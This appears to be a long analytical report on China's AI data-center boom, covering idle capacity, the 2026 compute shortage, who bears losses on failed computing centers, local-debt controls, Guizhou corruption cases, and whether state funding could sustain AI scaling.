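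Putting every idle chip to work would not have ended the shortage for long. Token use doubled about every two and a half months, on average, between early 2024 and March 2026. At that pace, demand would soon have absorbed the idle chips even if they had made up half of China's usable AI chips. Growth has probably slowed since, and developers keep finding ways to do more with each chip, but the idle centers were never a large reserve compared with what AI companies wanted.

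### A survey of more than 1,000 facilities

The best independent survey of Chinese data centers comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which compiled a database, building by building, of more than 1,000 facilities run by over 60 operators. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, September 2026) puts China's capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Another 20 gigawatts or so in China have scheduled completion dates, and companies have announced about 30 more.

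Everlyn and colleagues object to what they call the lazy assumption that China's data centers are empty. Their strongest evidence is the list of tenants. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it from other companies. In the first half of 2026, the data center companies GDS and VNET signed orders from large customers for 1.3 gigawatts of space. They won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and 2026, so other landlords must have won most of them.

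But Everlyn and colleagues also accept that vacancy is high and that landlords compete hard on price. They trace this to the industry's history. American companies have for years built huge campuses for a few very large tenants, while Chinese operators started with retail customers, who typically rent a few racks each. State carriers dominated the Chinese business in the 2010s. When AI companies arrived and wanted whole buildings, the older sites stayed partly empty and there were too few suitable ones.

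Power is one reason an AI company can't simply rent the empty racks. According to Deloitte, a server with eight of Nvidia's H800 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, close to the limit of a traditional rack. Suppose an older hall has 100 racks with 4 kilowatts for each. Forty of these servers, one per rack, would use all the hall's power. Its rack rate would be 40 percent, but it couldn't power another AI server in any of the 60 empty racks.

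Gigawatts measure buildings and power supply, so the survey can't show how many AI chips are idle. A rough calculation suggests that AI chips use less than a quarter of the 24 gigawatts. Including cooling, China's 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute would need a little over 3 gigawatts if it all came from H100 servers, or about 5 if it all came from Huawei systems like the one SemiAnalysis examined in 2025.

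Much of the vacancy may therefore be in buildings that have never housed an AI chip. These buildings lose money for their landlords but don't keep scarce chips from anyone. They may become useful when chips arrive, if the owners can upgrade the power and cooling. But Chinese companies routinely finish a 100-megawatt facility in less than a year, so the landlord of an unsuitable old building can't rely on long waits for new ones to bring in tenants.

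### Did the early builders turn out to be right?

The shortage gives defenders of the building boom a good argument, because officials built ahead of demand that later came. The history of some centers supports this argument.

| Center | Reported use | Main customers or services |
|---|---|---|
| Yisuan cluster, Qingyang, Gansu | Nearly 80 percent since opening in 2024 | Image generation for the photo-app company Meitu; AI training |
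| Ningbo AI supercomputing center, Zhejiang | Over 80 percent since January 2023 | More than 40 organizations, including research users |
| Lichuan AI computing center, Hubei | Over 80 percent within three months | DeepSeek and iFlytek models for tourism, schools, hospitals and government |

The figure for Qingyang comes from Huanqiu and the others from CAICT. All three centers had reasons to publicize a high rate. The figures may also measure different things, since the word for Lichuan's rate is closer to "filled" than "used."

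Qingyang is far inland, in one of the poorer hub provinces, but customers in the east rented its cluster. The cluster has about 10,000 chips and a rated speed of 2,500 PFLOPS, so each chip is only about a quarter as fast as an H100. The operator has since begun a much larger cluster of domestic chips with Tencent Cloud and the chip designer Enflame. A remote center with modest chips can evidently succeed if the cluster is big enough and someone finds the customers.

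Buying early is expensive, however, when the equipment ages quickly. If the 2.4-million-yuan H100 server from the break-even calculation stood idle for two years and customers then rented it 90 percent of the time at 85,000 yuan a month, its owner would lose about 700,000 yuan over the server's life. With only six idle months, the owner would make about 350,000 yuan. Owners whose good chips had come into service shortly before the 2026 boom therefore benefited more from it than cities that had been waiting for tenants since 2023.

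A few older centers have found new uses. Lichuan installed every version of DeepSeek's models in February 2025, alongside the iFlytek model it already had, and the high rate followed. An AI center in Chongqing adapted six sizes of a DeepSeek model to run on its Huawei chips. Gui'an, a data center district in Guizhou that used to specialize in storage, bought new equipment that added 116 PFLOPS of AI compute, about as much as 15 H100 servers. None of the three was an empty center that filled up after replacing its old AI chips.

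### Waste or the wrong kind of capacity?

The western city's center is a clear example of waste. Helen Fang, head of industrial research at HSBC, told Che in 2024 that idle government-backed centers tended to be far from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand. Careful planners could have discovered both problems before building. The Strategist reports that Guizhou, which ranks fourth in the country by capacity, has not made a profit on its data centers despite heavy subsidies.

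The Strategist's broader argument that many Chinese data centers could become stranded assets is weaker because it doesn't discuss the shortage, which Caixin had reported the month before. The Strategist also treats electricity discounts for centers with domestic chips as evidence of weak demand, although it accepts that officials introduced the discounts to offset the chips' extra power use.

The shortage makes it harder to blame idle data centers on weak demand for AI. In 2024, the manager of an empty center could plausibly say that customers would come once AI became popular. By mid-2026, AI companies were rationing their services and paying much more for chips. If a center was still idle then, potential customers didn't want its compute, couldn't use it, or didn't know it existed.

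Most of the evidence from 2026 fits the view that cities had bought the wrong kind of capacity. Liang found idle equipment mainly at the lower end of the market, and Everlyn and colleagues found a surplus of buildings designed for small tenants. Xuchang's 2024 plan to buy V100 chips shows how a city could end up with both. The remedy may be cheap when the problem is software or sales, as in Lichuan, but it is much more expensive when the chips are obsolete, because replacing them can cost more than the building did.

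Calling the problem a mismatch also suits the industry, because it implies that nobody built too much and that the answer is better scheduling, more services and newer chips, which the people making this argument often sell. Buying the wrong chips without consulting the intended customers wastes money whether the result is called a mismatch or overbuilding. The distinction matters mainly for what a city should do next. It can try to adapt a poorly matched center, but if no plausible change would attract customers, it should sell the equipment and stop paying for the site.

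Nobody has published a count of idle AI chips by model and site, though the industry ministry's new monitoring system could presumably produce one. Without that count, it is hard to tell how much of the idle capacity is worth adapting, or how many centers resemble the one outside the western city rather than Qingyang.

Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, shows signs of both a compute shortage and idle capacity. It hosts clusters of more than 10,000 chips for ByteDance's cloud business and the computing company Paratera, and 96 percent of its capacity is AI compute. But in June 2026, an article in China Information News listed utilization among the things the city still had to improve. Hohhot also offers 50 million yuan a year in compute vouchers to attract users. It had about 125,000 PFLOPS at the time and aimed to have more than 400,000 by the end of the year. The expansion is a reasonable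 response to the shortage if large tenants have already ordered most of the new chips, but if the city is adding them to meet its target, it may have even more idle capacity in 2027.

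## Who absorbs data-center losses, and when Beijing intervenes

When a computing center fails to earn back its cost, the owner can keep the equipment on its books at close to the purchase price. The bank can extend the loan, the city can add a subsidy, or a richer state company can take over the site. The owner can also sell the chips and close.

### How one loss can fall on different people

Suppose a city company builds a data center for 1 billion yuan, with 400 million from the city and a 600 million bank loan. The center attracts few customers, and its lifetime earnings after running costs are worth only 300 million yuan. Before interest, the loss is 700 million.

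| What happens next | City loses (million yuan) | Bank loses | Carrier loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company goes bankrupt and the bank takes the center | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| The city subsidizes the company until it has repaid the loan | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| A state carrier takes over the center and its loan | 400 | 0 | 300 |

The total is the same in every row. If the carrier were China Mobile, its outside shareholders would bear about 94 million of the 300 million, because they own nearly a third of the company.

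Extending the loan postpones the decision. The bank still counts the 600 million as an asset, the company reports no large loss, and the servers get older. The total loss falls only if somebody can make better use of the equipment. If a cloud company could earn 500 million yuan from the center, selling it to that company would reduce the total loss to 500 million, whatever the sale price.

### What public records show

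There seems to be no public record of a city company delaying a write-down on a named computing center, but an owner that did this would have nothing to announce. It could easily delay the loss by spreading the cost of its servers over more years. For a 2.4-million-yuan server, using eight years instead of five cuts the yearly charge from 480,000 yuan to 300,000, even if no customer wants the server after year five.

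Banks are on record as having lengthened the repayment periods on loans to local-government financing vehicles, but not on loans to a named computing center. In December 2022, Zunyi Road and Bridge Construction, a financing vehicle in Guizhou, announced that its banks had extended 15.6 billion yuan of loans to 20 years, with only interest due for the first ten. The company was short of cash, so the extension was a rescue rather than patient lending.

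Banks may be less willing to accommodate newer borrowers. *As China’s Hidden Local Debts Shrink, a New Challenge Emerges* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that banks are reluctant to take on financing vehicles' large operating debts, some of which carry high interest and break the rules.

When a financing vehicle runs out of money, some lenders are hurt more than others. S&P Global China Ratings' mid-year review of 2026 found that the vehicles' public bonds have held up, but that the vehicles keep missing payments on "non-standard" debt, which includes trust loans and leases. An earlier review by the agency (2026) found that most of the vehicles that missed such payments in 2025 belonged to counties or districts. A company that leases servers to a county's computing center could therefore lose money well before any bondholder does.

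Subsidies are the best-documented response, because cities advertise their compute vouchers and power discounts, but recipients sometimes fail anyway. *Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026), an investment-promotion website's article that draws on Xinhua, describes local governments paying computing firms without properly checking their business, then finding few assets left to sell when the firms fail or their owners flee.

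Examples of carriers taking over failed local centers are harder to find. The closest thing is a plan, which Reuters reported in July 2025, for the industry ministry to work with the three carriers to connect data centers and sell their surplus computing power (Malay Mail, 2025). Such sales may bring a center customers, but the city keeps the debt. In Wuhan, a district government took over the failed chip maker Hongxin, which suggests that a local government may end up doing the rescue itself if no stronger company wants the assets.

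Reuters counted cancelled projects, but there seems to be no public list of data centers that opened and later closed, or of the prices their chips sold for.

### Michael Pettis on moving losses

Michael Pettis, who teaches finance at Peking University, makes a similar argument about Chinese debt as a whole in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Real Problem with Debt Is Not a Financial Crisis* (2026). He accepts that Beijing can probably prevent a banking collapse, because China owes most of its debt in a currency its own government creates. But a project that uses up more than it produces has already made the country poorer. Printing money or extending loans can change who pays and when, but can't bring back the labor, materials and energy the project used.

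Pettis's main historical example is the bank cleanup that began in 1999. Four new state companies bought about 1.4 trillion yuan of bad loans from the largest state banks at face value, although the loans were worth far less. They paid mainly with ten-year bonds issued to the same banks, and repaying those bonds depended on collecting from the insolvent borrowers.

Households covered most of the cost, according to Pettis's *Who Paid for China's Last Debt Cleanup* (2026). The government held deposit rates down, often below inflation, so that banks and borrowers had cheap money. A family with 100,000 yuan in the bank at 2 percent loses about 1,000 yuan of buying power a year when prices rise by 3 percent. Pettis estimates that such transfers may have reached 5 percent of GDP a year at their height, and blames them for much of the fall in consumption from 63.9 percent of GDP in 2000 to 49.4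 percent in 2010. Most economists describe the decade differently, usually attributing its trade surplus, which grew as consumption shrank, to China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

The current cleanup of local debt also moves liabilities onto official books. Hidden debt, which local governments are expected to repay but keep off those books, fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion two years later, according to Caixin's *China Slashes Hidden Local Government Debt by Half in Two Years* (2026). Local governments largely replaced it with official bonds. If a city replaces 1 billion yuan of borrowing at 6 percent with a bond at 2.5 percent, it still owes 1 billion yuan but saves 35 million yuan a year in interest. The old lender loses that income, but it gets its principal back and no longer bears the risk of default.

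A recent data center loan probably wouldn't qualify for this help. The program covers hidden debt that already existed, but a center like Xuchang's borrowed in 2024 and later, through a company that is supposed to repay the bank from its own income.

Pettis also describes the harm caused by uncertainty about who will pay. In *The Real Problem with Debt* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, Pettis writes that households protect themselves by saving more, companies by postponing projects, and local governments by paying suppliers late. A city that expects to cover a data center's debts might also pay its suppliers late, which could hurt a local software firm that had nothing to do with the project.

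AI compute is a small part of China's debt problem. Reuters found 24.7 billion yuan of state procurement for data centers in 2024. Even if all of it had been funded with debt and wasted, it would equal about 0.4 percent of the hidden debt that remained at the end of 2025. Losses on this scale could ruin a county company, but they could not bring down the banking system.

### Benefits that the owner can't collect

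Pettis accepts that a railway can be worth building even if it loses money, because passengers save time and the towns along the line do more business. Supporters of state-funded compute could reply that a computing center can have similar benefits. If a drug company rents chips for 1 million yuan and saves 5 million on laboratory work, its net gain of 4 million does not appear in the center's accounts. The center may also train engineers who later work elsewhere, or help a domestic chip maker find faults in its software.

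For the 1-billion-yuan center in the example, benefits of this kind would have to be worth 700 million yuan. That isn't impossible for a busy center, but an empty one produces no such benefits. Delayed demand also does more damage to a data center than to a railway, because a railway still has most of its useful life left after ten years without passengers, while a server is nearly worthless after five idle years.

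The benefits also count only if customers couldn't have got them otherwise. Customers could often have rented elsewhere in 2024, when rents were falling, but many could not in the shortage of 2026. The reply is therefore much stronger for a center that had suitable chips running by then.

Oliver Melton and Logan Wright think China's leaders sincerely believe that investment in technology will raise national productivity enough to pay for the failed investments, Pettis writes in *Rebalancing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2026). Pettis suspects the belief is attractive partly because the alternative, shifting income from producers to households, would be so painful. Japan in the 1980s also had impressive technology and very high investment, but its growth fell from around 5 percent a year to under 1 percent in the decade after 1991.

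The comparison with Japan is a useful warning, but we can't infer much about AI compute from it. Much of Japan's bad investment went into roads, bridges and property, and China could waste money on those and still benefit from its data centers.

### Guizhou's early bet

Guizhou is a good place to look for the long-term results, because it started early. The poor, mountainous province was known for tobacco and spirits when it became China's first pilot zone for big data in 2014, as Zhang writes in *Small and Close or Big and Far Away*. By 2017 it was holding a yearly exhibition that attracted companies such as Dell and Qualcomm, and its capital, Guiyang, had turned a cluster of hill towns into a district of skyscrapers, according to WGBH's *A Remote Chinese Province Uses Its Climate* (2017).

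The province did get its data centers, including Huawei's largest, which is in the Gui'an district and has room for almost a million servers. When Zhang visited in May 2023, he found a few bored foreign engineers and some elderly locals on otherwise empty streets. But a data center employs few people even when it is full, so the empty streets are little evidence of how many servers are there.

The Strategist reports that Guizhou has made no profit on its data centers and that the province ranks only 22nd by GDP. The ranking is weak evidence of failure, since Guizhou was already poor. A fairer test would compare the taxes, wages and rents the data centers brought in with the land, power discounts and subsidies the province gave up, but nobody seems to have published that calculation.

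Guizhou's debts are much better documented. S&P Global China Ratings lists the province among the places where overdue payments were concentrated in the first half of 2026, and Zunyi was one of the worst-affected cities in 2025. After Beijing ordered indebted regions to restrict building, Guizhou expected its spending on major projects to fall by 60 percent in a year, according to a Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets.

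Most of this debt should not be attributed to data centers. Guizhou also built high-speed railways, bridges, tunnels and airports, which are expensive in the mountains, and companies such as Huawei built their own data centers. The province's figures don't show how much it borrowed for computing.

When a project depends on subsidies, a delay in payment can quickly become a problem for its lenders. In March 2026, investigators announced a corruption inquiry into Zhang Yin, the former head of Guizhou's transport department. The inquiry delayed subsidies to infrastructure projects, which then had difficulty servicing their loans, according to Caixin's *China Corruption Probe Highlights Local Debt Strains* (2026). A computing center that relies on vouchers or city payments could face the same problem.

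### Corruption cases in Guizhou's big-data sector

Investigators have also gone through much of the leadership of Guizhou's big-data program.

| Official | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zong Wen | Second-ranking official in Gui'an | Under investigation from October 2021, later expelled from the party |
| Ma Ningyu | First director of the provincial big-data administration | Under investigation from August 2024 |
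| Jing Yaping | Later director of the same body | Under investigation from February 2025, sentenced in March 2026 |
| Li Gang | Its former chief engineer | Under investigation from May 2025 |
| Xu Hao | Chairman of Guizhou Big Data Industry Group | Under investigation from about September 2025 |
| Kang Keyan | The group's first chairman | Under investigation from April 2026 |

Most of the dates come from Caixin's *Former Chairman of Guizhou Big Data Giant Probed in Corruption Sweep* (2026). Jing Yaping had promoted Guizhou's cooperation with Huawei's cloud business, according to Caixin's *Former Provincial Big Data Official Investigated for Corruption* (2025). The court sentenced Jing to ten years and nine months in prison for taking bribes, according to GMT8 Press's *Jing Yaping was sentenced to ten years and nine months* (2026).

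These cases, like the Big Fund investigations, don't show that Beijing punishes officials for losing money. But bribery could help explain some bad purchases, because an official who takes money from a supplier has a reason to approve servers that nobody needs.

The South China Morning Post reported that Party investigators accused Zong of making irrational investments for the sake of "political achievements." The public accusations don't make clear whether those investments included data centers.

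The party expelled Wu Shenghua, a former vice governor of Guizhou, in January 2026 for corruption and for violating its orders on local debt, according to Caixin's *Former Vice Governor of Guizhou Expelled for Failing to Curb Local Debt* (2026). Because the accusations included bribery, it is hard to know whether the debt violations alone would have ended Wu's career.

### The list of high-debt regions

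All four remote computing hubs, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, were on the central government's list of 12 high-debt regions. Chongqing and Tianjin, which belong to two other hubs, were also on the list. *Jilin Becomes Second Province in China to Exit High-Debt-Risk List* (Chen, 2026) names the remaining six as Liaoning, Jilin, Heilongjiang, Guangxi, Yunnan and Qinghai.

In late September 2023, the State Council restricted new borrowing in these regions and allowed them to start only certain state-funded projects, such as those that the central government had approved. The Inquirer's *China’s cabinet curbs debt growth in 12 ‘high risk’ regions* relays Reuters' account of the order. Around the end of the year, the State Council told local governments and state banks to delay or halt projects that had used less than half of their planned investment, according to The Christian Science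 Monitor's *China wants to grow its economy. So why is it halting construction?*

China Policy's *investment projects restricted in 12 highly-indebted provinces* describes rules that left local officials some room for exceptions. Officials could no longer start most highway and city infrastructure projects, but they could keep borrowing for projects that served people's basic needs or appeared in the national five-year plan. For anything else, they had to show a need and a clear source of money, and in principle could not take out loans.

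The published accounts don't specify where data centers should be built. A project in a national hub had a better chance of approval than most, because the NDRC had chosen the hub. The limits applied to state-funded projects, so they presumably did little to stop the companies that lease data centers to ByteDance from building in Inner Mongolia.

By late January 2026, only Inner Mongolia and Jilin had left the list. Inner Mongolia announced its exit in August 2025. Ningxia had applied by March 2025 but was still waiting. The economist Yuan Haixia told Chen that a region that leaves gets more freedom to invest but less help with its debts.

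Gansu was still on the list when its governor presented plans to raise the Qingyang cluster's computing capacity from just over 100,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025 to more than 150,000 in 2026 (Hu and Ma 2026). Chongqing was also on it that January, five months before the city set its target of 100,000 PFLOPS. Regions on the list could evidently still plan large expansions, though private companies may pay for much of the work.

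Qingyang may also benefit from the central government's credit. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank based in Beijing, is considering a $410 million loan for the city's computing park, with the People's Republic of China as the borrower. The loan would pay for shared infrastructure such as roads and a water-recycling plant, not data centers, according to the project page for AIIB's *Gansu Qingyang Eastern-Data-Western-Computing National Hub Green and Low-Carbon Infrastructure Demonstration Project*. If the park doesn't earn enough, the central government, not Qingyang, would have to repay AIIB, though the province may still have to repay the finance ministry.

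### Beijing's brakes on new building

Central officials were worried about careless building before the AI boom. In December 2021 the NDRC issued a plan intended partly to prevent "haphazard development" of data centers, according to China Daily's *Green data centers in focus* (2021). The restrictions have since become more specific.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | National target for filled racks, and a limit on new large centers in cities with too many empty ones |
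| March 2025 | Closer review of new projects, and a ban on local governments joining small ones |
| July 2025 | Xi Jinping's public criticism of duplicated projects |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan calling for coordinated, orderly construction |
| April 2026 | Higher-level review of government projects in some regions and industries |

The two most often quoted thresholds come from the *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a plan by the NDRC and other agencies to reduce data centers' energy use. The plan set a target of filling at least 60 percent of racks nationwide by the end of 2025. This target applies to the country as a whole, although The Strategist describes it as a minimum for every data center. By June 2026, 71.4 percent of China's racks were filled.

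The other threshold is 50 percent. If a city has data centers that have been open for more than a year and less than half of its rack space is filled, officials should "in principle" not plan new clusters or large centers there. A city with two 2,000-rack centers, one 90 percent full and the other 20 percent full, has an overall rate of 55 percent, so it can plan a third. An owner could also raise the rate by filling racks with old servers.

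The 50 percent rule applied only to large data centers, which China officially defines as those with at least 3,000 standard racks, so Xuchang's 600-rack center would have been exempt. The NDRC addressed this gap in 2025, during a national review of the industry. According to W.Media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power*, which summarizes findings by Reuters, the NDRC barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects and began to examine projects planned after March 20 more closely.

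At a meeting on urban development in July 2025, Xi complained that officials always proposed the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The People's Daily put the remarks on its front page, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). Xi also warned against officials who invest recklessly and move on before the debts come due. The next month the NDRC warned against disorderly competition in AI, Fortune (2025) reported.

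The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) made some of this national policy. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads the plan's call for the "orderly construction of computing infrastructure" as a return of central control over where capacity goes. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the same collection that the plan supports national hub clusters and even larger ones. Its drafters wanted fewer careless local projects but more compute overall.

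In April 2026, the State Council's General Office called for higher-level officials to review government projects in regions and industries with particular debt risks, according to S&P Global China Ratings. Tighter limits may follow. According to Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026), rumors circulated in July that the NDRC and the industry ministry had told local governments which kinds of data centers they could still build, but the agencies had not published any such guidance.

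### Are the rules enforced?

Cancellations are the best available evidence. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found 11 cancelled data center projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025, about six times as many per year.

But state spending on these projects grew even faster, from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, with another 12.4 billion in 2025 by the time of the report. Cancellations per billion yuan spent fell from about 4.6 in 2023 to about 2.7 in the later period. Projects may have become larger, which would lower the ratio without any change in officials' behavior. Still, the rise in cancellations alone doesn't prove that Beijing became much stricter.

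It is also unclear who decided to cancel the projects. W.Media attributes the cancellations to local governments' doubts about returns. A city that drops a project because rents have collapsed would probably have done so without a central rule. There seems to be no public record of officials rejecting a named project because its city was below the 50 percent threshold.

Most of the 2025 spending went to Xinjiang, which is neither one of the eight hubs nor on the high-debt list. The debt rules may have pushed some construction there, but cheap power and land could explain the choice just as well.

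### Less spending, or different spenders?

Beijing's restrictions fall mainly on local governments, while central agencies and the carriers take on a larger share of the work. Total spending on AI compute isn't being cut. Officials want more than four times as much capacity in 2030 as in mid-2026, and the national network plan assumes trillions of yuan of investment.

China Mobile and China Unicom together invested about 24.5 billion yuan in computing in the first half of 2026, and their investment was growing by 70 percent a year or more. Reuters found about the same amount of state procurement for all of 2024, though that total measures something different and may include some of the carriers' own projects.

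The draft plan to finance data centers mainly with central debt and state funds would shift even more of the cost to the central government. In August 2025 an NDRC spokesperson said policymakers were also considering more central spending on projects related to people's well-being, to relieve heavily indebted local governments.

So far, though, Beijing has centralized control over new projects faster than it has taken on their costs. Gansu, Chongqing and Hohhot were still planning large increases in 2026. Total local spending on AI compute may even have kept rising, but confirming this would require a newer count of procurement.

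Shifting projects to the carriers could reduce future losses, because carriers already have business customers and can wait longer for a center to fill. It could also increase losses, because a carrier with tens of billions of yuan in yearly profit can keep building in the wrong place much longer than a county, which usually has to stop when its bank refuses to lend.

None of the measures requires a city to write down or close an old center. A county that opened one in 2024 and has few tenants may no longer be able to build another, but it still has to repay the loan on the first.

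## Could state money carry AI scaling if firms' returns stay thin?

Scaling means training and running AI models with more and more compute. In China, private companies pay for the largest training runs, and their models have earned little so far. If that continues, the companies may spend less, and the state would have to decide whether to pay instead.

### Who is paying now

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent $20 billion on capital goods such as chips, servers and buildings in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Everlyn and colleagues found that all three had negative free cash flow for the first time on record, meaning that their running costs and capital spending exceeded the cash they brought in. ByteDance, which is not included in the $20 billion, plans to spend about 200 billion yuan this year and rents about a fifth of China's delivered data center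 capacity.

Alibaba and Tencent reported again in November. The table shows the third quarter in billions of yuan.

| | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 271.5 | 207.3 |
| Operating profit | 29.1 | 68.1 (adjusted) |
| Capital spending | 50.5, up 60 percent | 81.4, up 527 percent |
| Free cash flow | −34.5 | −69.1 |

The revenue and capital spending figures come from Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026). Alibaba's other figures come from 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026), and Tencent's operating profit figure comes from Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

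Tencent's free cash flow was negative 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, mainly because the company paid for a lot of computing power in advance. TMTPost's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026) reports that free cash flow would have been positive 16.9 billion without those prepayments, which implies that they came to about 86 billion. Tencent also paid 65.1 billion for capital goods, bringing the total to about 151 billion. This one private company therefore paid out about 1.5 times as much in the quarter as the draft public plan for a national network of data centers would spend, since 2 trillion yuan over five years averages 100 billion a quarter.

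Tencent can probably sustain this spending for a while. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the prepayments had peaked and that capital spending would stay near its current level through 2027 before declining.

Alibaba's accounts show more clearly where returns are thin. Its cloud business made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan on revenue of 61 billion. Its AI laboratory and applications, including the Qwen app, had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion, three times the loss of a year earlier and more than the cloud business's profit. Alibaba partly blamed the loss on inference costs for the Qwen app, which rise as people use it more. The laboratory is also a customer of the cloud business, so some of the cloud profit is a transfer inside the company.

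Still, outside customers paid Alibaba's cloud business 64 percent more than a year earlier, and the chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects investments in AI computing to pay for themselves within three years. A company can evidently lose money on its models and still do well by renting out computers. If Wu is right, the state won't need to replace the largest firms as funders of AI computing.

They do need to get through the next two years. Wu expects Alibaba's cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of 2028. In August the company sold HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) of new shares to pay for AI, which would cover about six months of outflow at the third quarter's rate. Its net profit is a poor guide to how long it can keep spending, because profit swings with the value of the company's investments. Profit fell 76 percent in the June quarter, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending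 lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026), then roughly tripled in the next.

The independent model developers have no e-commerce or gaming businesses to fund them. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus in Ulanqab cost $8.4 billion. Zhipu, MiniMax and two chip designers raised $2.4 billion in their January listings, less than a third of that amount. DeepSeek's October funding round would pay for nearly two such campuses, and the state investors' share of it would pay for half of one.

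### The comparison with American spending

The largest American cloud and internet companies (hyperscalers) were set to make $760 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to Trivium China. The table compares that figure with three Chinese totals, which overlap and so can't be added together.

| Chinese spending | Billion dollars a year | Percent of American spending |
|---|---|---|
| Draft public plan, 2 trillion yuan over five years | 59 | 8 |
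| NDRC forecast, 4 trillion yuan over five years | 118 | 16 |
| Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance at their recent pace | About 109 | 14 |

The total in the last row, about 730 billion yuan, is four times the combined third-quarter capital spending of Alibaba and Tencent, plus ByteDance's planned spending for the year. This is roughly consistent with a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American companies outspent the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one.

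Carnegie's *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives a lower estimate of American spending, about $670 billion, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP. Using this figure would raise the draft plan's share from 8 to 9 percent.

Most of the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan is supposed to come from enterprises, so part of it could disappear if the large private firms cut their spending.

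Exchange rates also distort the comparison, because a yuan buys roughly twice as much in ordinary goods and labor in China as its dollar equivalent buys in the United States. Suppose an American data center costs $100 million, with $75 million for chips and servers and $25 million for the building, power equipment and labor. If chips and servers cost the same in China and everything else costs half as much, the Chinese center costs $87.5 million. The draft plan's $59 billion would then buy as much as $67 billion does in the United States, or about 9 percent of what the hyperscalers spend.

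Chips could raise the cost, however. If the Chinese buyer has to use domestic chips and pays 50 percent more for the same computing, the center costs $125 million despite the cheap building. The $59 billion would then be equivalent to only $47 billion, or about 6 percent. Cheap Chinese construction can't make up the difference, because chips are most of the cost.

The draft plan would cost about 0.3 percent of China's GDP a year, so the gap doesn't mean that Beijing has run out of money. If China spent the same share of GDP on data centers as the United States does, it would spend about 2.8 trillion yuan a year, seven times the plan.

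### The case that state money could carry scaling

China's central government can afford to spend much more than it has proposed, and it can wait years for returns. Its newest venture and chip funds last 15 to 20 years, long enough to hold shares in a model developer that earns nothing until the mid-2030s.

A lack of finance constrains smaller firms. In written testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Chan listed access to both capital and compute among the limits on Chinese AI companies. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites a Brookings commentary that says the same. State money could relieve at least the capital constraint.

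The state carriers can also accept returns that a private landlord would refuse. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the carriers still own a third of the country's data center capacity. The power supply is another large public contribution. China's grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years. Much of that investment would be necessary even without AI, but it spares data center owners expense and delay.

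Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China, takes this argument further in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026). He suggests that Chinese technology companies may rely as much on state-backed data centers as on their own, and so have had less need to spend. If so, the eight-to-one ratio partly reflects who owns the data centers, and the state is already paying some of the cost of scaling.

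Ma presents this only as one possible reason for the gap, and it probably explains just a small part. A company that rents a data center still pays for it, but may record the rent as an operating cost instead of capital spending. The state saves its tenant money only when it charges less than a private owner would.

The saving also depends on what the state owns. In a hypothetical data center costing 100 million yuan, the building costs 25 million and lasts 20 years, and the servers cost 75 million and last five. An owner who wants an annual return of 10 percent on the original cost has to charge about 26 million a year before power and staff. If a state carrier owns the building and accepts a 2 percent return on it, the annual charge falls by 2 million, or 8 percent. If the carrier also owns the servers and accepts 2 percent on everything, the charge falls by 8 million, or 30 percent. ByteDance,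 the largest tenant, appears to own its chips, so it would probably get only the smaller saving.

State and private money can be hard to separate. VNET, a listed company, signed the deal for the Ulanqab campus with the city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, which belongs to a provincial state-owned group.

Beijing's ability to pay for the largest training runs is more certain than its willingness. The consultancy Creative Strategies, in *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, argues that China sees AI as an arms race between countries and won't decide on near-term returns alone. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in machines than about the race for the most capable model. These views are compatible, since a government could accept heavy losses to put AI into factories and hospitals and still refuse to pay for a model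 that costs ten times as much as the last one.

### Private users and scattered sites

State money mostly isn't spent where large training runs happen. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu train the leading Chinese models. They choose their own chips and sites, so a city that builds a computing center for them can't make them train there. Some of the best sites have been abroad.

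If planners spent all of the draft plan's $59 billion a year on campuses the size of Ulanqab's, they could build seven a year. Dividing the money equally among China's 31 provincial-level regions would give each $1.9 billion, less than a quarter of the cost of one campus. Officials would not divide it equally, but eight hubs and many provinces outside them are asking for a share. The more of them that receive funding, the more of the money will go to inference centers instead of training.

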